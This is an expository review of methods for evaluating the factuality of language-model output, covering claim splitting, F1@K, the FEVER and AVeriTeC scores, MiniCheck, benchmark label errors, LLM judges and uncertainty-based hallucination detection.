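$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

$P$ is the precision, and $R_K$ is the recall, which reaches its maximum once the response contains $K$ supported claims. F1@K is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. It is zero when the response contains no supported claims ($S = 0$).

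Amatya and colleagues found a good example of why recall is needed when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods meant to make models more factual. After training with one of these methods, FAITH, the model answered requests for biographies very briefly, averaging 0.4 supported claims per response. Its precision was the highest of all, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the model without this added training. With $K$ set to 20, its recall was 1.9%, compared with 47.2% for the model without the added training.

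However, $K$ has no natural value. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a successor to SAFE that sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses under comparison, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) treats $K$ as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. The method in *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts a list of reference facts from documents about the question, then measures how many of them the response covers. For Curie, the list would probably include the chemistry prize, so an answer that omitted the prize would lose recall even if all its claims were true. This seems better than a fixed $K$, although the list depends on what the search returns and how a program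 splits those results into facts.

SAFE's verdicts have also drawn criticism. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that another checker, BAFE, agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did. This is partly because SAFE reads search snippets rather than whole pages. Several paragraphs of the actor Antonio Gasalla's Wikipedia page support the statement that he had appeared in numerous plays, but SAFE rejected it because the snippets didn't make this explicit.

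The VeriScore paper raises a different objection, that SAFE's relevance check throws away many verifiable claims. Amatya and colleagues found evidence both for and against such a check. When they added a relevance filter to VeriScore, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other requests, so true but irrelevant claims had been raising the scores considerably. But when two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, they judged the filter correct on 99% of the claims it kept and only 55% of those it removed.

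In the same audit, VeriScore matched the two annotators' consensus on 84% of the claims, while the annotators matched each other on 78%. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many claims that count against a model may therefore be true claims for which the search found no support. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers.

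### One sentence, three scores

The Curie sentence shows how much depends on the cutting. The last column of the table uses $K = 5$, chosen for illustration.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won two Nobel Prizes; both prizes in physics | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won two Nobel Prizes; first prize in physics; second prize in physics | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.80 |

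Every row has the same text and the same mistake. F1@K widens the gap between the last two rows because the extra supported claim raises both precision and recall. If $K$ is a median, a splitter that cuts every response more finely will also raise $K$, which offsets some of the advantage. This offset occurs only when the same splitter has processed all the responses, so scores from different splitters are not comparable.

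Splitting text into claims is harder because people disagree about what counts as one fact. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote detailed guidelines and applied them to 13 German administrative documents. Two people independently annotated three of the documents, and seven language models were given the same guidelines. Agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models, especially over how finely to split sentences containing "and" or "if". They ask, for example, how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall." The study was small and covered one kind of document, but automated claim extraction is inconsistent elsewhere too. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same extraction twice, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

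### How splitting goes wrong

The most familiar error is lost context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If a splitter keeps only "France has a population of 64.5 million", a verifier may find a figure for another year, or one that includes the overseas departments, and reject a correct statement. Restoring the context can also introduce errors. In the TriQua tests, VeriScore produced self-contained claims most often, but it sometimes added information that was not in the original text.

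Over-splitting fills the list with trivial claims. Magomere and colleagues give "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" as the kind of claim that FActScore's splitter produces. Such claims are nearly always true, even when they come from a false statement, so they raise the score. One biography in Min and colleagues' data lists television shows that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in. The splitter turned each title into two claims, that Garcia appeared in the show and that it is a TV show. When Wikipedia didn't support the appearance, the human annotators marked the other claim irrelevant. An automatic checker without that label would count the other claim as correct, so the model would get half credit for an invented appearance.

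A splitter can also change the meaning of the text. If it turns "both in physics" into "one in physics and one in chemistry", it has corrected the chatbot's answer, and the score applies to a text the chatbot never wrote. The risk is greater when the splitter is a language model that can supply the right answer. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives a similar example involving a date of birth.

Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. Given the whole Curie sentence, a verifier might find pages confirming Warsaw, 1867 and a physics prize, and accept the entire sentence on that basis. Magomere and colleagues tested DyDecomp, a method that learns when to split and leaves most text unsplit. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, it produced fewer than two claims per answer. It recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. They think this is because a search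 for a long, mixed passage is unlikely to return a page that contradicts one detail. DyDecomp also used a different verifier from the other methods, so the lack of splitting may not be the only cause.

No way of splitting a passage into claims helps when the claims are all true but mislead together. Consider this invented passage: "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with her husband in 1903. He died in 1906. She never won another Nobel Prize in physics." Every claim is true, but a reader would probably conclude that she won no other Nobel Prize, when in fact she won the chemistry prize in 1911. Min and colleagues give a milder example, a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but describes her removal from the line of succession without explaining how she returned to it. They warn that FActScore may not suit writing that deceives by implication. AVeriTeC's "conflicting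 evidence/cherrypicking" verdict covers such claims, but a checker has to consider the whole passage to use it.

### Do better splitters give better verdicts?

Huang proposed three measures of how well a claim has been split into parts. Completeness estimates whether the parts together cover the original claim. Correctness is the share of parts that follow from the original claim, and semantic entropy is higher when there are many parts that don't repeat one another. Huang trained a small splitter, DecModel, using these measures as the reward. It scored 93.7% on completeness and 99.0% on correctness, while the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 95.7% and 94.8%. The test was fairly easy because its claims averaged only about 1.5 parts.

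The good splits did not lead to better fact-checking. Huang ran seven checkers on a standard benchmark, and all seven were less accurate with DecModel's claims than with the unsplit ones. With GPT-4's splits, three improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Liu and colleagues found much the same on short claims when they tested TriQua. The table's first row gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims), and the other rows give F1.

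| Test | Verifier | Unsplit | Existing splitter | New splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 (GPT-4) | 72.4 (DecModel) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5 397B | 86.2 | 83.6 (VeriScore) | 85.9 (TriQua) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5 122B | 87.6 | 82.5 (VeriScore) | 83.5 (TriQua) |

One reason is that these tests accept a claim only if every part passes. Suppose a verifier accepts each true part 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will accept a true sentence with two parts about 90% of the time, but one with eleven parts only about 57% of the time. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that TriQua lost most of its accuracy by rejecting supported claims. They also checked 50 errors by hand and attributed many to faulty or ambiguous labels in the benchmark, so the true gap may be smaller.

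These tests also supplied the evidence with the claim, which removes one of the main reasons for splitting, that a narrow claim makes a better search query. Magomere and colleagues did include retrieval. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to split text, rewarding it for well-formed claims and for claims that their chosen verifier judged correctly. Over six test sets, it averaged 8.1 claims per text and a macro-F1 of 71.8 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), while FActScore's splitter averaged 22.9 claims and scored 65.5. On single sentences from PerplexityAI, their model averaged 2.4 claims and scored 73.2, while FActScore's splitter averaged 10.8 and scored 65.7, as expected from the arithmetic about true parts.

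The training may matter less than this comparison suggests. The same 8B model scored 69.8 with VeriScore's prompt and no extra training, and a 70B model scored 71.3 with Magomere and colleagues' prompt. The trained splitter also depends on its verifier. With a different verifier, its macro-F1 on the Copilot answers fell from 59 to 19.

TriQua splits a claim into a core statement and qualifiers, and scores each separately. In the sentence about France, the core is the population figure, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion of the overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2 of 3, whereas VeriScore would give it 0 of 1. On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored, TriQua's scores with Qwen3.5 397B differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses simple statements without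 qualifiers. The gain is small, and the practical benefit is more that TriQua identifies which detail is wrong.

On this evidence, splitting is worthwhile for long answers, where someone needs to know which parts are false. When a claim is short and the evidence is already available, a strong model does at least as well without splitting it.

### Checkable and worth checking

Choosing claims is an older problem than splitting them. A politician's speech has far more sentences than a newsroom can investigate, so the classical outline of fact-checking starts with claim detection. Researchers call a claim check-worthy if evidence could settle it and the public has some interest in the answer. "Unemployment has halved since I took office" meets both conditions. "Our best days lie ahead" is not check-worthy because evidence couldn't settle it, and neither is "I grew up near a river", which could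 be checked but which few people would care about.

Systems for generated text mostly test whether a claim can be checked, not whether it is worth checking. The detection step in Magomere and colleagues' method, for example, checks whether a sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute. Neither FActScore nor F1@K gives important claims more weight, so Marie Curie's birth year counts as much as the fields of her Nobel Prizes. The relevance check in SAFE is closer to a test of check-worthiness, but it measures a claim's relevance to the user's question rather than the harm an error would do.

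Leaving out a claim also has different effects in the two settings. If a newsroom overlooks a politician's claim, that claim goes unchecked, but the verdicts on other claims don't change. When a program scores a chatbot, every claim it leaves out changes the denominator of the score. Leaving out claims that are hard to verify will usually raise the score, even though the text is no more accurate.

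### Long research reports

Checking only some claims is hard to avoid with "deep research" systems, which search the web and write reports that can run to tens of thousands of characters. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 such reports in the second half of 2025 by giving the same 100 tasks to nine commercial systems. Its checker divides each report into sections and gives each section to an agent built on GPT-5 mini, which picks out statements and searches for evidence. The agent has instructions to concentrate on core claims that public sources can settle, especially those about numbers, dates, events, places and people, rather than verify every sentence.

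The agent labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. A statement that is partly right and partly wrong counts as wrong, so the Curie sentence would score 0 of 1 if the agent treated it as one statement. The table gives averages per report.

| System | Length in characters | Statements checked | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 30,800 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% |
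| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51,800 | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek | 5,500 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |
| OpenAI | 41,300 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29,800 | 37.5 | 27.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 72.4% |
| Doubao | 48,400 | 80.8 | 56.1 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4 | 11,000 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26,300 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% |
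| Perplexity | 13,700 | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |

Gemini and DeepSeek have almost the same share of correct statements, but Gemini's reports contain more than three times as many of them. The final column measures precision, like FActScore, so it does not reflect this difference in number.

The agent also checked far fewer statements, relative to report length, for some systems than for others. Dividing report length by the number of statements checked gives about one statement for every 220 characters of a DeepSeek or Perplexity report, and one for every 900 characters of an OpenAI report. Long reports may contain more discussion and fewer facts for their length, or the agent may skip more of the facts. We can't tell which from the published averages, so the share of checked statements that were right may not hold for the rest of the report.

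To test the agent's verdicts, Wang and colleagues had four experts label 80 statements. The agent agreed with them on 73%, counting wrong and unknown as the same answer. A reviewer then examined 20 of the disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them, but the reviewer had help from GPT-5.2 and so was not fully independent of the kind of system being tested. Because the experts judged individual statements, their labels don't show how often the agent failed to check a false claim.

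## How is success measured, and do the old scores still fit?

In classical fact verification, a system usually gets credit for a correct verdict only if it also finds good evidence. A hallucination detector usually gets credit for giving false statements higher scores than true ones, whether or not it finds evidence. A system can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, even on the same text.

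### Scores that require evidence

The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system gets both the label and the evidence right:

$$\text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i]\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,l_i = \text{NEI, or } \hat{E}_i \text{ contains a full gold set}\,]$$

$N$ is the number of claims, $l_i$ is the annotators' label, $\hat{l}_i$ is the system's label and $\hat{E}_i$ is the set of sentences the system returned. A gold set is a group of sentences that the annotators judged enough to settle the claim. Some claims have several gold sets, and the system only has to return one of them in full. NEI claims have none, so only the label counts. On the claim about the Rodney King riots, a system that returns only one of the two sentences it needs scores zero, even if its label is right.

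Some researchers use a looser version. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint accuracy that requires the right label and at least one gold sentence. The riots claim would then count as correct with half its evidence missing, so the two scores are not comparable.

FEVER's scoring program can check for exact sentences because all the evidence comes from one copy of Wikipedia. On the web, many pages state the same fact in different words. The AVeriTeC score therefore measures how well a system's evidence matches the annotators' evidence and counts the verdict only if the match is above a threshold.

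Schlichtkrull and colleagues first measured the match with Hungarian METEOR. METEOR compares the words of two texts, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs up the two sets of evidence to maximise their total similarity. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) gives an example of what this misses. To compare alcohol consumption in South Africa with other countries, a fact-checker could start from its rank (ninth of 53 African countries in 2016) or its average consumption (7.1 litres per person). Both are reasonable, but the two answers have few words in common.

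Their replacement, Ev2R, has a language model split both sets of evidence into atomic facts and check each fact against the other set. Recall is the share of the annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports, and precision is the share of the system's facts that the annotators' evidence supports. The full score also includes a classifier:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}F_1 + \frac{1}{2}\,p(l \mid c, \hat{E})$$

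$F_1$ combines precision and recall. The last term is the probability that the classifier assigns to the annotators' verdict $l$, given the claim $c$ and the retrieved evidence $\hat{E}$. This term gives some credit to evidence that differs from the annotators' evidence but still leads to the right verdict.

Akhtar and colleagues compared these scores with 278 human ratings of evidence from the 2024 AVeriTeC competition. One rating recorded whether the evidence led to the same verdict as the annotators' evidence. It had a correlation of −0.03 with Hungarian METEOR and 0.50 with the full Ev2R score, using GPT-4o. When they removed a large part of the evidence, plain METEOR fell by 31% and Ev2R's recall by 60%. When they only added noise, METEOR fell by 32% and Ev2R's recall by 2%. Replacing words with synonyms affected Ev2R's recall more than METEOR, lowering it by 11% compared with 8%.

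### The 2025 AVeriTeC competition

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the first AVeriTeC competition to use Ev2R. The organisers used only Ev2R's recall score, so that systems would not lose credit for useful background the annotators had left out. A verdict counted if recall was above 0.5, so for a claim with four reference facts, a system had to cover at least three. Only its first ten pieces of evidence counted.

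The test set had 1,000 claims from 2024. Teams had to use models with downloadable weights, run them on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. AIC CTU won with a score of 0.33, against 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* also gives the old scores for most of the systems on the same claims.

| System | Old score (Hungarian METEOR) | Average evidence recall (Ev2R) | New score |
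|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The AIC CTU team won under the new score, but under the old one it would have come fifth and the baseline first. The team had finished third the year before with much the same design and was surprised to win. It thinks the new scoring was part of the reason, and also mentions that competitors had found a way to raise the old score by submitting duplicate evidence.

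Human ratings support the new ranking. Participants and volunteers rated 198 samples of evidence and found that AIC CTU's evidence covered the annotators' evidence best. The new evidence score correlated with human ratings at about 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance, whereas the old score's correlations had been close to zero the year before. The new score can still be seriously wrong. One system's evidence scored highly because its wording resembled the annotators' evidence, although its numbers contradicted theirs. Another sample scored low, although a human rater had given it full marks.

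The organisers also left out Ev2R's classifier, the part that had best matched human judgements about verdicts. In the 2024 tests, the classifier alone had a correlation of 0.49 with verdict agreement, while recall with GPT-4o reached only 0.31.

Recall alone doesn't penalize extra text. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, report that recall on the development set rose from 0.37 with ten sentences to 0.52 with ten whole documents. Some of that gain is real, because longer passages contain more of the needed facts, but recall doesn't measure how much irrelevant text they also contain. In the 2026 competition on claims with pictures, Cao and colleagues limited each piece of evidence to 1,500 tokens. The winner scored 0.55 and the baseline 0.11, but these results aren't comparable with the 2025 ones because the threshold was 0.3 instead of 0.5.

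The AVeriTeC score also gives little information about how well a system abstains when it should. Only 4.2% of the 2025 claims were NEI and 1.7% were conflicting, while 72% were refuted, so a system can ignore the first two verdicts with little effect on its score. Some teams never predicted those verdicts, and no system scored above 0.1 on either group.

The teams searched a prepared store of about 1,000 web addresses per claim, which always included the annotators' sources. The organisers built this store from many search queries, some based on the annotators' questions and answers. On a sample of 20 claims, this process found complete evidence for 19, while searching for the claim itself did so for six. A system that does well with the store could therefore do much worse with an ordinary search engine.

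### AUC and base rates

Researchers usually rank hallucination detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose a detector gives two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The false claim has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true claim, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random would average 0.5.

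AUC is convenient because it can be calculated without choosing a threshold, the score above which a claim counts as suspect. Anyone using the detector still has to choose one. If we divide all five scores by ten, the AUC stays at 0.83, but a program that flags claims above 0.5 would now flag none. A detector can also have an AUC of 1 without producing any evidence a reader could check.

Neither AUC nor accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are false. In practice, the base rate matters a great deal. For example, a checker that catches 90% of false claims and passes 90% of true ones might be used on two sets of 1,000 claims.

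| | 5% of claims false | 50% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| True claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
| Flags that are right | 32% | 90% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 14% | 50% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but about two out of three flags in the first are false alarms. An editor who noticed this would probably start ignoring the flags. A test set with equal numbers of true and false claims resembles the second column, while text from a good chatbot may be closer to the first.

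The last row matters for anyone who uses a checker to compare chatbots. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are false, this checker will report 14%. We can correct for this if we know how often the checker is right. With $r$ as the share of false claims it catches, $a$ as the share of true claims it wrongly flags, and $f$ as the share of all claims it flags, the true error rate is

$$\pi = \frac{f - a}{r - a} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

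The correction works only if $r$ and $a$ are the same for the new text as they were in testing.

### Merging refuted and NEI

Most scores for generated text, including FActScore, use two main labels, "supported" and "not supported". Deng and colleagues observe that evaluations of generated answers tend to merge "refuted" and "not enough information" (NEI) in this way. For example, a chatbot might say that both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics and that she disliked coffee. The evidence contradicts the first claim, and a checker may find nothing about the second. Both would count as "not supported", although the first needs a correction and the second needs another search or a warning to the reader.

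Merging the labels also hides retrieval failures. When a search misses the relevant page, a true claim gets the same label as a false one. A checker that always confused "refuted" with "not enough information" would still get a perfect score. And if a hallucination is a claim known to be false, as Liu and colleagues define it, nobody can calculate a hallucination rate from the merged labels.

A practical reason for merging labels is that outright contradictions can be rare in generated text, so a separate score for them would depend on few examples. But researchers could keep all three labels in the data and merge them only when calculating a score.

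### MiniCheck and LLM-AggreFact

The main example of applying entailment checking to generated text is MiniCheck, a small model (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). *MiniCheck* treats problems such as checking a summary against an article or a chatbot's answer against search results as one task, deciding whether a document supports a sentence. If there are several documents, the sentence passes when any one of them supports it.

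Tang and colleagues thought the usual entailment datasets were too simple for this, so they had GPT-4 produce harder examples. GPT-3.5 first split a claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, and then it wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving one sentence out gives a very similar document that probably doesn't support the claim. A second method removes sentences from real documents. Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an older entailment dataset.

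LLM-AggreFact is a benchmark for testing fact-checkers that combines ten existing datasets. People had labelled the sentences in it, most of them written by language models, as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so a checker that labelled every sentence as supported would get 50%.

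| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI only | 770 million | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore, an earlier small checker | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not published | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Not published | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck-FT5 nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. The lower cost matters because checking one short biography fact by fact can take more than 100 comparisons. The systems in the first and third rows use the same underlying model, so the 13-point difference between them comes from the training examples. The entailment method therefore carried over well to generated text, but the older training data did not.

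Later work shows that checkers with similar average scores can judge sentences differently. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on an expanded version of LLM-AggreFact. A larger, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model scored 77.4% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 76.2%, but they often flagged different sentences as unsupported. On five of the study's 14 datasets, fewer than half of the sentences flagged by either model were flagged by both. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of supported sentences and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while the MiniCheck model's figures were nearly the reverse.

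Correcting for base rates is therefore risky on new text, because the rates the correction needs vary between datasets. On one set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by about 12 points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by about 11. For whole summaries, which count as unsupported if any sentence is, the errors grew to 18 and 21 points. When Godbole and Jia used the checkers to compare pairs of text-writing systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged about 26% of the pairs on average, and the larger MiniCheck model about 20%. These mistakes were about whether the difference between two systems was statistically significant, and no checker reversed the order of two systems that differed significantly.

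The checkers also relied heavily on shared words. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported sentences that copied most of their wording from the document. They tended to reject supported sentences that used different wording. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) likewise found that misleading word overlap was the most common cause of error on LLM-AggreFact, affecting 5.3% of all examples. Failure to combine separate pieces of evidence affected another 4.6%.

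### How many of the labels are wrong?

Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. They had first used a language model to filter out statements that nobody could verify without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They judged 117 of the labels wrong and another 159 examples ambiguous, 16% in total. They warn that this figure doesn't apply to the full datasets, because they filtered the examples and did not check every one by hand.

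To find the errors, they ran four language models on every example and looked for disagreement with the official label. Three more model-based checks assessed whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. People then reviewed the 344 examples that passed. The review was difficult, taking an average of four minutes per example, and the reviewers' initial agreement was 52%. In one ambiguous case, the document mentions "United" and the statement mentions the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. The correct label depends on whether the checker may use knowledge of the nickname.

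Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. The scores are macro-F1, and none of these models had examples in its prompt.

| Checker | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st of 9) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |

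Seo and colleagues left the four models that had found the errors out of this ranking, which was sensible but may not remove the bias. Reviewers saw an example only if at least one of those models had disagreed with its label, so cleaning the data was almost certain to raise the scores of similar models. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, reviewers never saw it. MiniCheck may be weaker than the first ranking suggested, but I would not treat the new order as settled.

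The same selection may explain why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. These examples were in the set because strong models had disagreed with their labels, so we should expect strong models to score low on them.

Other differences between large and small checkers are harder to dismiss. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 scored 88.7 on the cleaned set. On claims that require several steps of reasoning across Wikipedia articles, it scored 85.3 and MiniCheck scored 74.9. The gap was only about three points on the examples from LLM-AggreFact. Seo and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on artificial examples that need several steps. This raised its score on the Wikipedia claims from 75.6 to 81.0, so better training data again helped small checkers.

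### Language models as judges

Researchers also use language models to grade other models' answers. This works best when the judging model has a reference answer. For a question about the fields of Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes, it can reject "both in physics" by comparing it with the reference "physics and chemistry", even if it has no other information about her. Without a reference, it has to find evidence or rely on its parametric knowledge.

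Comparing evidence with a reference helps only if the comparison allows for other good answers. In tests by Akhtar and colleagues on AVeriTeC evidence, GPT-4o's scores without a reference correlated with human judgements at 0.24, and Ev2R's recall scores, which use a reference, correlated at 0.31. On FEVER, scoring without a reference did better, at 0.46 compared with 0.15 for recall. FEVER claims can have several valid sets of evidence, and the test compared one set with another, so a low match often did not mean that the evidence was bad.

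The choice of judge matters too. On AVeriTeC, Akhtar and colleagues found that the full Ev2R score had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements when GPT-4o did the comparison, 0.32 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.13 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They say the choice of judge has a limited effect, but these results suggest otherwise. All three models date from 2024, and newer judges may vary less. Researchers should still name the judge when they publish a score, since changing it can change the result. For the 2026 competition, Cao and colleagues replaced a closed Gemini judge with Gemma 3 27B, whose weights anyone can download, so that others could repeat the scoring.

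Shared errors are more dangerous when the judge has no reference. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts all the correct answers. It also accepts half of the first chatbot's 20 wrong answers, because it learned the same falsehoods, but none of the second chatbot's. The first chatbot will score 90% and the second 80%. Running the judge again won't reveal the problem. Choosing a judge from another company may not either, since Pavlíček and colleagues found that models from different companies can make largely the same errors. Having people label a sample of each chatbot's answers would reveal the difference in the judge's errors.

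### Outdated outputs and leaked claims

Su and colleagues worry that stored model outputs soon become outdated. Their worry also applies to tests of checkers, because a checker's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text, as Godbole and Jia found. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points, but that of larger models by only 0.8 points. A checker tested on old outputs may therefore give misleading results on new ones.

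One response is to collect newer and harder outputs. Qi and colleagues describe FaithBench, which contains summaries, written by ten recent models, that were difficult for hallucination detectors to judge. Such a set will also age, and because its examples are unusually hard, it can't show how a detector performs on ordinary text. Another response is to store questions instead of outputs, as Su and colleagues do. Each new model's answers must then be graded, usually by a language model.

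When a test uses a fixed set of human claims, the claims and the articles that check them get into the training data of later models, which can then recall a verdict instead of working it out. The organisers of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition tried to prevent this by using claims from 2024. But the most popular model among the teams, Qwen3, probably had training data up to March 2025, three months after the last claim. The AIC CTU team list this overlap among the possible reasons for their success. Requiring evidence gives some protection that AUC does not, because a system that has memorised only the verdict will fail the evidence threshold.

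Testing on new claims reduces leakage but makes it harder to compare results from different years. Refuted claims made up 62.0% of the AVeriTeC test set in 2023, 66.5% in 2024 and 71.9% in 2025. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore have gained about ten points of label accuracy in two years. To measure progress, researchers have to run old and new systems on the same new claims. This is often impossible with commercial models, because companies change or withdraw them. That is one reason the organisers required downloadable models in 2025.

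## Can a model's internal signals replace external evidence?

A classical entailment model needed evidence because it stored few facts about the world. Large language models store many, and several methods use this knowledge to catch errors without a search. Most look for signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities or answers that change from one attempt to the next. Others train a classifier to recognise false statements from the model's activations. These methods find many errors with few resources, but they can't replace evidence in general, mainly because a model that has learned a falsehood usually repeats it with confidence.

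### Token probabilities

The simplest signal is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ in a sentence of $J$ tokens, the length-normalised score is

$$U_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p_j$$

A high score means the model gave its own words low probabilities. Each extra token lowers a sentence's total probability, so without the division by $J$, long sentences would score high just for being long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that dividing by length has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

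Averaging a model's uncertainty over a sentence can hide one doubtful word. Suppose a sentence about Marie Curie has twelve tokens, and the model gives eleven of them a probability of 0.95 but gives "physics" only 0.2. The average negative log-probability is 0.18, compared with 0.05 if "physics" had also received 0.95. The value for the least likely token rises from 0.05 to 1.61, so some detectors use that instead of the average.

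Entropy also takes account of the words the model could have written:

$$H_j = -\sum_{w} p_j(w)\log p_j(w)$$

The sum runs over every candidate $w$ for position $j$. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and high when many words are about equally likely. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". A model will probably give "footballer" a high probability after the first. After the second, many professions are plausible, so whichever one the model writes is likely to be a guess.

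Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but some commercial services don't release them. They also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model that has stored the correct field for Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize may still divide its probability between "chemistry" and "the field of chemistry".

### Agreement among samples

SelfCheckGPT needs only the text that a model returns. Its premise is that a model will keep repeating a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary. The program generates more answers to the same prompt, 20 in the original tests, and compares each sentence of the first answer with all of them. In one version, an entailment model makes the comparison:

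$$S(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{sample } n \text{ contradicts } r)$$

Here $r$ is the sentence and $N$ is the number of samples. This is the verdict step of classical verification, with the generator's other answers as evidence. Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence and counts how often it answers no.

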